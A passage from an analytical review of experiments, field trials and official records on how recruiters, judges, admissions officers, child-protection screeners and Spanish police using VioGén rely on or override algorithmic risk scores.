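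Agreement rates, like acceptance rates in an office, need careful interpretation. A recruiter who never looked at the 75 percent tool's advice would still have agreed with it about 61 percent of the time if she was as accurate as the recruiters without a tool and her mistakes were unrelated to the tool's. The actual rate was 53 percent. Combined with the recruiters' 75 percent accuracy, this would mean that they rejected more than nine in ten of the tool's wrong recommendations and nearly a third of its right ones. People who spent half a minute on a résumé are very unlikely to have found errors that well. The low agreement rate is better evidence that they were wary of the tool than that they checked it carefully.

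Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters got most of the benefit of the weaker tool. Among the 72 percent who said they had considerable experience in recruiting, it raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. With the near-perfect tool, experienced recruiters gained less than the others, 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people thinking for themselves whatever tool they have, which helps when the tool is poor and hurts when it is excellent.

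That explanation is plausible, and it differs from the aviation research, in which experts became complacent too. But the comparison for the weaker tool is shaky, because the 2.7-point gap between the two groups is smaller than its standard error of about 3. If the explanation is right, an agency can't count on experience to make its staff override selectively, because the same habit would lead a veteran caseworker to correct a bad tool and spoil the output of a good one.

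### Mock defendants

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants did one part of a bail judge's job, estimating how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, chosen at random from a set of 500. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what had happened next.

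Every profile listed the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offence, previous arrests, previous convictions and any earlier failure to appear. One group of 250 participants saw only the profile. The other 304 participants also saw a risk score from a tool that Green and Chen had built using all of these facts except race and gender. The tool was about as accurate as those that American courts use.

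A prediction earned 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Predicting a 50 percent risk therefore earned 0.75 either way, while predicting 10 percent earned 0.99 if the defendant complied and 0.19 if he didn't. People averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the tool's own predictions would have earned 0.807. With a predicted risk of 50 percent as the threshold, the false positive rate was 17.7 percent for people without the score, 14.8 percent for people with it and 10.1 percent for the tool alone.

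The score made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. Reporting only one of these findings could make the tool look like a success or a failure.

These differences are also weak evidence about attention. The 500 came from a larger set of released defendants, 29.8 percent of whom broke the terms of their release. If the rate among the 500 was similar, someone who read nothing and answered "30 percent" every time would have averaged about 0.79. That is slightly better than the people who had both the profile and the score, and much better than those who had only the profile.

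Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people. If *c* is the average prediction about a defendant among people without the score, *t* the average among people with it, and *r* the score itself, then its influence is:

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Suppose people who don't see the score put a man's risk at 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see the score put his risk at 42 percent. The second group's estimate is closer to the score by 12 of the 20 points, so the influence is 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61, which means people gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

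An influence of 0.61 could come from people who skipped the profile or from people who read it and reasonably concluded that the score was more reliable. Of the 156 participants who described their method, 79 said they started from the score and adjusted it, 58 said they formed their own view first, ten said they followed the score completely, and nine said they ignored it. Those who followed the score completely did best and those who ignored it did worst, but both groups were small and the methods were self-reported.

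The pattern of adjustments suggests that many participants read the profiles. They tended to go above the score for defendants who were young, had a violent charge, had many previous arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. The tool had already counted these factors, so participants were counting them twice. They went above the score for 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. Green and Chen attribute this difference to the Black defendants' longer records rather than to a direct response to race. They did find a direct association between race and the score's influence when the score was higher than people's unaided estimates. In those cases, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

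Closer reading could do harm in this experiment. Apart from race and gender, the profile contained only the information used to calculate the score, so a participant who studied it had no legitimate information to add. A judge who listens to a defendant might learn that he missed court because he was in hospital. The experiment can't show whether she would use that information well, because no participant had anything like it.

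Green and Chen then varied how they presented the score and added a second task, in which people assessed loan applications. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports that almost every form of presentation improved accuracy, but none led people to rely on the tool more when it performed well and less when it performed badly. Participants couldn't tell how well the tool was performing, so they had little reason to start checking it.

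Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2019 experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on judges and risk tools, that participants changed their predictions in response to algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases. They conclude that advice has modest effects in the laboratory.

But the 7 percent and the 0.61 measure different things. Green and Chen measured how far people moved towards the score, and left out defendants for whom the score and the unaided estimate were nearly the same. The 7 percent is a share of all cases, and in many of those the advice may have agreed with what the participant already thought. If it agreed 70 percent of the time, for example, participants changed their minds in nearly a quarter of the cases where it disagreed. People may also be reluctant to drop an answer they have already given,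 so the order in which they see the file and the advice could matter.

### The same facts, weighed differently

A judge estimates the risk a defendant poses and also decides how much risk is acceptable, given what detention would do to the defendant. A risk score could make her estimate more accurate but still make her decision worse, by leading her to give risk more weight than the law requires.

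In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 laypeople make mock decisions about either pretrial detention or government loans. In the detention task, seeing an algorithmic risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, so they would, for instance, distinguish more sharply between a 20 percent risk and a 40 percent risk. This change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loans task, seeing a score made participants more cautious in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. In both tasks, the change worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

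If a judge gives more weight to risk, a defendant's job and sick child count for relatively less, even when the judge has read about them. This is also a loss of attention, but it wouldn't show up in the time the judge spent or in a log of the documents opened.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan found a more dramatic change in an experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the study and quotes it at length. Each judge read one written case about a person convicted of a drug offence and chose between probation, jail and prison. The researchers randomly varied whether the defendant was fairly poor (a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school) or fairly affluent (a computer technician with a degree), and whether the file included risk assessment information.

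| Probability of jail or prison | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer defendant when they had no risk information and harsher towards him when they did, although the information was the same for both men. The researchers suggest that poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. They think the risk information prompted judges to consider the future, so the background that had counted in the poorer man's favour began to count against him.

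The defendant's circumstances mattered about as much when judges had the risk information as when they didn't. The difference between the two defendants was 13.7 percentage points without the information and 16.8 points in the opposite direction with it. If the score had led judges to see a member of a class and lose sight of the individual, as some worry, those circumstances should have mattered less. But schooling and occupation also place a man in a class, so judges may have reacted to a stereotype both with and without the score. The experiment didn't vary anything that the defendant said for himself.

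The risk information affected judges' decisions, but the effect does not appear in the average. If equal numbers of judges read each version, the overall rate of incarceration was about 53 percent both with and without the information.

The size of the effect is uncertain. About 85 judges read each version, so any one of the four percentages could be off by ten points or so. The reversal held after the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction, but they hadn't predicted it. They also deliberately chose a case on the border between probation and incarceration, where extraneous considerations can have the most influence. They expected a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

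### Two scores for one applicant

Admissions officers were making real decisions in the experiment reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), whereas the judges knew that their answers would send no defendant to prison. A highly selective American university had started showing its officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the applicant was to be admitted given the university's past decisions. The university wanted to help officers decide where to direct their limited attention as applications rose and many applicants stopped submitting test scores.

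Researchers can't knowingly give real applicants misleading scores to see whether anyone notices. Lee and colleagues instead built two models of similar accuracy, one from a single year of past applications and one from two years. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, they chose at random which model's score the officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. An officer who relied on the score would therefore be more likely to admit an applicant when shown the higher of the two.

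Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score increased the chance of admission by only an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). The estimates switched between positive and negative as the gap between the scores grew, whereas the effect should have grown with the gap if officers relied on the score.

The result is less conclusive than it looks because few applicants got in. When the models disagreed, the admission rate was about 4.0 percent with the lower score and 4.4 percent with the higher one. The study can rule out an increase much larger than one percentage point, but an increase of one point would still raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

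Lee and colleagues point out that officers who pay little attention to the score would produce the same result as officers who give it considerable weight but treat a 6 and a 7 almost alike. The two groups would behave differently if the university adopted a cruder tool or began to treat scores as recommendations.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if no officer had seen the scores, because the models had been trained to predict the university's choices from applicants' records and essays. The rise therefore doesn't show that the scores mattered to decisions, though Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that they did.

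The experiment also had no group of applications without scores, so it tests whether a particular score sways an officer, but not whether seeing any score changes how she reads. The university intended the scores to help officers decide which applications to read early and which were at risk of being overlooked. The scores could have helped with that, or they could have led officers to skim applications with low scores. Either could have happened with little change in who was admitted. Lee and colleagues recorded admissions but not reading time, and they say their result doesn't show that officers were providing the oversight expected of them.

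Still, laypeople judging mock defendants moved about 60 percent of the way towards a score, while the admissions officers barely moved, if at all. The evidence on whether expertise explains this difference is mixed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also insisted on their own judgment, but the judges in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment became about 15 points more or less likely to choose incarceration depending on the risk information. The admissions officers differed in other ways too. They had long files that included essays and letters of recommendation, and their university described the score as a rough signal and did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone. Lee and colleagues varied only the score, so they can't say which of these conditions made the difference.

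### Paper files and small stakes

Random assignment lets all these experiments isolate a tool's effect, which an agency's own statistics can't do. When an office introduces a tool, it often changes its caseload, staff or rules at about the same time, and any of those could alter how closely people read. Dell'Acqua's recruiters differed systematically only in the tool they had, so the 75 percent tool itself made its users slower. It is harder to say whether it would also slow a benefit caseworker.

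One reason is that participants had very little to gain by examining the cases closely. In the first of Green and Chen's experiments on mock defendants, each prediction paid at most eight cents. A participant who matched the tool's accuracy would have earned about ten cents more over all 25 predictions than one with the average accuracy of people who saw no score. The typical participant finished in 12 minutes, including a tutorial and two questionnaires, which leaves less than half a minute per defendant. When examining a case takes effort and being right earns so little, the model from the previous section predicts that people will rely on whatever the screen shows them. A judge has much more reason to examine a case, although she may also be short of time if she has 40 more to hear that morning.

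The files were also unusually clean. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, likewise asked laypeople to predict rearrests from short written cases. The method is useful because everyone receives the same facts and later records show who was right. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants in such studies see only consistent information that is relevant to risk. Judges face police reports, statements from victims and unstructured clinical opinions, some of which will mislead them. The experiments may therefore understate both the help and the harm a tool could bring, because their files contain no irrelevant details for it to help readers ignore and are too short for it to make readers miss an important one.

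Feedback can also distort the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a well-known study in which laypeople predicted reoffending well compared with a commercial risk tool. They attribute much of that success to feedback, because the researchers told participants after each case whether they had been right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. Officials rarely get feedback, so those studies are a better guide to their work.

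The experiments were short, too. Participants had little time to become complacent in an hour with 44 résumés. An official who may use the same tool for years might start accepting its recommendations without checking them, or might see enough bad ones to stop reading them. Participants also knew that someone would score their answers, which may have kept them more alert than they would be at work.

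As in the flight simulators, there was also nobody present who could interrupt, object or answer a question. Only the admissions files contained much in the person's own words, in essays that applicants had polished in advance. A defendant in court may be harder to overlook than a written profile, in which case the experiments exaggerate how far a score could draw a judge's attention away from him. But listening to him also takes up the judge's time, and a score gives her a respectable reason to cut him short. Experiments with written cases can't show which effect is stronger.

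Lee and colleagues' method could help show how scores affect officials' attention to claimants, without giving anyone a score known to be less accurate. An agency with two equally accurate versions of a tool could choose between them at random for each claimant. It could then compare how long officials spend, which documents they open and how many questions they ask when the claimant's score happens to be high or low.

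## Field trials and natural experiments in courts and child protection

Some courts and child-protection agencies have let researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score from an automated tool. In other places, researchers have learned from accidents, such as a software fault that displayed wrong scores. The decision-makers were professionals doing their ordinary jobs, and their choices determined who had to pay bail and which families an investigator visited.

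### Odd and even case numbers

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score for people who have just been arrested. It rates their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, based on their age and criminal record but not their race or gender. It also flags those who may commit a violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

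*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbering, so the two groups of defendants should have differed only by chance. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

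The analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first year. According to Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, it evaluated only one judge.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

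| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The printout changed who had to pay, as the other rows show, although the first row alone suggests that it made no difference. The judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high ratings, which would partly cancel out in the average.

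Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, 70 percent is how often the judge agreed with recommendations the judge had not seen. An agency that knew only this figure could not tell whether the judge had received the PSA or read the file.

### Whether the printout reduced mistakes

Judges can mistakenly release someone on a signature bond who then misses court, or demand cash from someone who would have returned to court without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because the person was never released on a signature bond.

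Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by comparing the two groups without trying to measure the error rate in either. For missed court dates, the error rate in a group is:

errors = (share who would return on a signature bond) − (share released on one who returned) + (share released on one who missed court)

The first term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from luck, so it cancels out when the two error rates are subtracted. The judge released 705 people on signature bonds in each group, of whom 218 missed court without the printout and 221 with it. By this formula, the error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

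The margin of error around the 0.8 points is roughly seven points either way, while the printout raised agreement with the PSA by less than six points. The trial could therefore have missed the effect even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, or if every one had introduced a new mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered", which is fair for large effects but not for effects as small as this change in decisions could produce.

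Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the PSA every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, on both missed court dates and violent crime. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The judge might have done better because of careful reading or because of leniency. If fewer than half of the people who had to post cash would have missed court on a signature bond, a judge who released everyone without reading anything would have made fewer mistakes about missed court dates than the real judge. In the group without printouts, 24 percent of those people missed court. The rate on signature bonds could be higher, since some of them may have been in jail, but it would have to be about twice as high to reach half.

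### Judges who depart from the score

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studied how judges used it. Part of the evidence comes from comparing people whose scores fell just below and just above a cut-off. These people are nearly alike but get different recommendations, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off shows how much the recommendation affects sentencing.

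Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence decreased over time. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory would instead predict growing reliance on a tool whose failures go unnoticed. The judges may have decided after a few years that the score added little to what they could see for themselves, or they may have gone back to their old habits. The decline in the tool's influence doesn't show how attentive they were under those habits.

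Judges' departures from the recommendations are also ambiguous evidence of attention to the offender. Their leniency relative to the recommendation varied with the offender's age, marital status and employment, which suggests that they looked at the person as well as the score, but a judge can read all three facts on a form in a few seconds. Black offenders also received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain this.

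Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also described in the same review, asked whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it in bail cases. The court assigned cases at random, so the 62 judges saw similar defendants and the researchers could compare their results. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. To find out how, the researchers collected details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses.

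The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address only weakly predicted misconduct. Adding the extra details to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for the more successful judges and worsened them for the others.

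This evidence suggests that both groups took in case details beyond the score. The successful judges seem to have picked more useful details and applied them more consistently. If so, reading more would not have helped the other judges much, because their problem was how they weighed what they read. But 62 judges are too few to establish this firmly, and a judge could have learned about violence against an adult from the charge alone.

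### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges or the use of automated tools as mental shortcuts. They point to the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides and the tool's fading influence in Virginia. They say this should calm lawyers' fears about automation bias, but they want more studies that follow judges over time. They synthesized studies found through targeted searches and don't claim to have covered everything.

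They are right about the crudest form of over-reliance. Suppose the Dane County judge adopted the recommendation without looking at the case in a share *b* of cases, and decided the rest as if there were no printout. If *a* is how often the judge agrees with the PSA without seeing it, then:

agreement with the printout = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 69.9 percent and agreement at 75.5 percent, *b* is about 19 percent, or between about 6 and 32 percent allowing for chance. Even at the top of that range, this judge was far from rubber-stamping every recommendation.

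But the calculation assumes that the judge deferred equally often in easy and hard cases. A judge who deferred only when the right decision looked obvious would have agreed with the PSA in most of those cases anyway. Such a judge could stop reading a large share of the files without changing the agreement rate much or changing how many people had to pay bail.

The null result on errors is consistent with very different behavior by judges. A judge might read the officer's account closely every time and treat the printout as one more document, or discard the printout and read the account just as closely. A judge could also look at little besides the charge, both before and after the tool arrived.

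Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review gives reasons to take the third judge seriously. They cite Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), who found that judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, and Dhami (2003) found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. Judges who already have a shortcut don't need a new one, so if a tool has little effect on them, that is evidence that they haven't adopted it as a shortcut, but not that they are weighing the whole case.

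The Dane County design also makes it hard to detect a change in the judge's general habits. The same judge saw printouts in about half of the cases for months. If the judge learned from them to concentrate on criminal history, or to hurry, that habit could have carried over to the odd-numbered cases, which had no printouts. Both groups would then have received less attention, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

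The evidence in all three court studies, as reported here, is decisions, case records and what defendants did afterwards. None of it records how long a judge spent on a case, which documents the judge read or how many questions the judge asked. Dane County would have been a good place to study this, because an observer could have timed the hearings and compared odd-numbered with even-numbered ones without knowing who later missed court.

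### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. She hears the allegation and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in county records. Since August 2016, software has also condensed those records into a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to go into foster care or to be the subject of another report. The highest-risk cases are labeled "mandatory", and a screener needs her supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

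After launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so the tool had been calculating scores from incorrect information. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, so the fault amounted to an accidental test with seeded errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. Their data cover 11,802 hotline reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

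The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its launch, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring families and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They investigated 71 percent of the reports whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before the launch.

Screeners didn't follow the score blindly either. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigators' later findings supported these choices, as they accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners also investigated about the same share of reports that should have carried the mandatory label, however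 low the displayed score was.

Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear correction only among the highest displayed scores. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all families with a mandatory label, and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. Some of those calls may have been worrying enough to justify a visit whatever the score. But to a family, an unnecessary investigation is also a failure of attention, and an agency that counted only the children it failed to protect wouldn't record it.

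There is no sign that the screeners realised the tool was faulty. They may have made up their minds during the call and paid little attention to a score that didn't fit what they had heard. This hardly matters for the question of attention to people, since either way the screeners had learned something about the family that the displayed score didn't contain. But De-Arteaga and colleagues infer this from the decisions and have no record of what each screener looked at.

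De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the screeners did so well. The screeners could still hear the call and open the original records, which had the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without it. If that experience was essential, the protection will weaken as staff retire and their replacements learn the job with a score already on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that showing the score alone may have helped. A list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, but it might instead have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

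### Two trials of scores for child protection

All screeners in Allegheny County got the tool on the same date, so comparing their decisions before and after its launch gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Two other counties have run randomised trials. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 referrals of children, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and made little difference for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

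The fall in later reports is good evidence that the score was useful, but it doesn't show how the supervisors used it. They may have read the files of high-scoring families more closely and found real danger there, or taken a high score as enough reason to act. Either approach would have helped the children if the score was accurate.

Grimon and Mills had more evidence about attention, because the agency they studied, in a large Colorado county, kept notes of its discussions. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. One member looked up records while another typed the main points into a shared document. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20. The score summarised the family's history with the agency and did not include the new allegation. The team heard the allegation in full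 before anyone looked at the score.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams investigated about the same share of families whether or not they had the score, and having it didn't make them more likely to choose high-scoring families. An agency that judged the tool by its acceptance rate would have concluded that it had no effect.

Yet hospital records suggest that teams with the score made better choices about which children to investigate. Children whose teams could see a score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this result is borderline (*p* = 0.068). They also did better on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment (*p* = 0.046). When teams with the score decided to investigate, the investigators, who didn't receive the score, found injuries in about 11 percent of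 children, compared with 6 percent when teams had decided without it.

### What the teams wrote down

Grimon and Mills compared the notes to find out how a score could improve decisions without anyone following it. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings, other children or custody (*p* = 0.059). They were also about four points more likely to use words that placed events in time or conveyed urgency, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). Both increases were from roughly 60 or 65 percent.

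Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long and disorganised history, leaving the team free to ask what had changed and who was looking after the children. Their study is the most direct field evidence for the view that a tool redirects attention. Their explanation also fits the finding that nearly all the reduction in harm was among complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital.

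The evidence from the notes is weak, though. Grimon and Mills registered the trial's design before they knew they would have the notes, so they chose the groups of words later. An earlier version of the paper reports that two more open-ended searches of the text found no patterns. A newer method found a small difference. Given one note written with the score and one written without it, the method would correctly identify which was which about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

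Some of the extra words may also come from writing down the scores. The tool scored each child in the household, and the note-keeper usually recorded the scores. Typing one score for the "older child" and another for the "younger child" adds a mention of siblings to the notes, even if the team discussed them no more than usual.

The length of the discussions didn't change significantly. If the tool saved the teams time looking up history, they seem to have spent it on the same family rather than getting through the list faster. Grimon and Mills cite a trial of a similar tool at another agency (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022), in which discussions were slightly shorter. The difference might be chance, or the two offices may have used the saved time differently.

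The score may also have worked as a reminder. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have prompted the teams to think about the family's history. There is some evidence against this: when a fault hid the score from teams that should have seen it, the children did no better than those in the comparison group. But opening the tool and finding no score may be a weaker reminder than seeing one.

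When teams did not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When they saw it, they investigated the two groups at comparable rates. This bears on the worry that a score makes officials see a member of a class instead of a person, because the score seems to have replaced a cruder classification, as its defenders would expect. The estimate is uncertain, however, because the whole trial included only about 170 Black children.

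The improvement in the children's health also calls for some caution, because Grimon and Mills had planned to measure the six kinds of hospital visit but not to combine them in this index. An earlier draft reported that the score made teams slightly less inclined to favour high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and they have removed those children from the analysis. The exclusion is reasonable, but it shows that findings about the teams' behaviour can easily change.

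Even if all these findings hold up, they concern attention to a file. The family isn't at the morning meeting, and if the team decides not to investigate, the family often never learns of the report. The team hears a caller's allegation against the parents, not the parents' own account. A bail judge who became more interested in a defendant's history would be doing what the Colorado teams did, but with the defendant in the room and perhaps only a minute or two to hear him.

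## Official records: how often and how fast reviewers accept the output

The trials in Wisconsin and Colorado each covered a few thousand people. Agencies' own records cover many more, but they usually come from offices where everyone uses the tool, so there is no comparison group. Spain has one of the largest sets of records. By January 2025, its police had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments with VioGén, a system for protecting women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The figure comes from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the Interior Ministry department that sets the rules for VioGén.

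VioGén grades the risk that the man will attack the woman again. A police officer fills in a form, the software calculates a grade, and the officer accepts or changes it. The officer is therefore both decision-maker and reviewer. The officer judges both the woman, whose protection depends on the grade, and the man, whom the police may watch because of it.

### From an interview to a grade

The ministry explains the form to officers in the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020). The form has 35 risk indicators, covering the history of violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerabilities, any children, and aggravating circumstances, such as her recently telling him she wants to leave. For some indicators, the officer also judges severity. A threat to get the woman sacked is mild, a threat to disfigure her is serious, and a threat to burn down the house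 with her and the children inside is very serious. Officers who are unsure between two levels should choose the more serious one.

The guide tells officers to let the woman describe what happened in her own way, ask open questions using her words, and avoid looking at the computer for long. They should then complete the form themselves from her account and other sources, asking her directly only about indicators they can't otherwise settle. Used this way, the form could improve the attention of an inexperienced officer, who might not know, for example, that an attempt to strangle someone is a very serious sign even if the victim needed no doctor.

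Practice may be different. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes an officer going through the online form with the woman and ticking each item as present or absent. In such an interview, she may never mention anything that isn't on the form.

The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). A total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme. The developers chose the cut-offs partly to avoid missing dangerous cases and partly to match the number of women in each grade to the resources available to protect them. A woman's grade can therefore be low partly because the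 police have more urgent cases.

Since 2019, the software has also calculated a homicide risk score and automatically raised the grade of some women who score highly on it. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. An officer who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the woman is close to the next grade or which answers kept her below it.

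### What it costs to disagree

Officers may raise the grade but not lower it. Under the 2025 rules, they can raise it after seeing the automatic result if they have noticed signs of danger that the form's indicators don't reflect. They don't need such grounds to accept the result.

Raising a grade also creates work, because each grade comes with protective measures that the police must apply immediately and a deadline for reassessing the woman. The last column below shows roughly how many reassessments the deadlines would require over a year if a woman's grade stayed the same.

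| Grade | Reassess within | Reassessments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low, no court measures in force | 90 days | 4 |
| Low, court measures in force | 60 days | 6 |
| Medium | 30 days | 12 |
| High | 7 days | 52 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 122 |

A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, according to an investigation republished by The Star. An officer responsible for 100 women has to make about 8 reassessments a week if all the women are at low risk without court measures, or about 23, plus any extra protective measures, if all are at medium risk. If the measures exceed what the officer can provide, the officer must also tell superiors and record the problem.

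These burdens can reduce overrides even among officers who listen carefully. Suppose correcting a grade that is too low is worth 1 to an officer, and the extra work of raising any grade subtracts 0.3. She will raise a grade only if she thinks the chance that it is too low is above 30 percent. If she has listened for two hours and puts the chance at 20 percent, she will leave the grade alone, and the record will look the same as if she hadn't listened. She may also begin to listen less, because little of what she hears will change what she does.

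When an officer wrongly accepts a low risk grade, the harm falls mainly on the woman. The state may eventually have to pay too. A Spanish court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of a woman whose husband killed her in 2016, a month after she had asked the Guardia Civil for protection. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reports that officers had concluded she was at little risk. An officer who accepted a low grade can at least cite the software in their defense. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report that covered VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation.

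Fear of blame could also have the opposite effect. An officer who worries about being held responsible for a woman's death can protect herself by raising the grade, since nobody is likely to criticise her for being too careful. A judge who considers releasing someone with a high score faces similar pressure. If officers seldom raise grades, either their workload and trust in the software outweigh this fear, or they think few of the grades are too low.

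The upward-only rule protects women when an officer takes the danger they face too lightly, but it gives officers little reason to look for evidence in the man's favour. An officer who notices that the software has overestimated the danger he poses can't lower the grade, although a later reassessment may lower it. Critics quoted by AlgorithmWatch complained that the police were assessing how dangerous a man was without talking to him. The 2025 rules include the man among the sources that officers should try to consult.

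### What 95 percent means

Officials told the New York Times in 2024 that officers accept VioGén's grade about 95 percent of the time. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch give the same figure and attribute it to a 2014 study, done before the ministry revised the form and added the homicide calculation. Eticas concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system".

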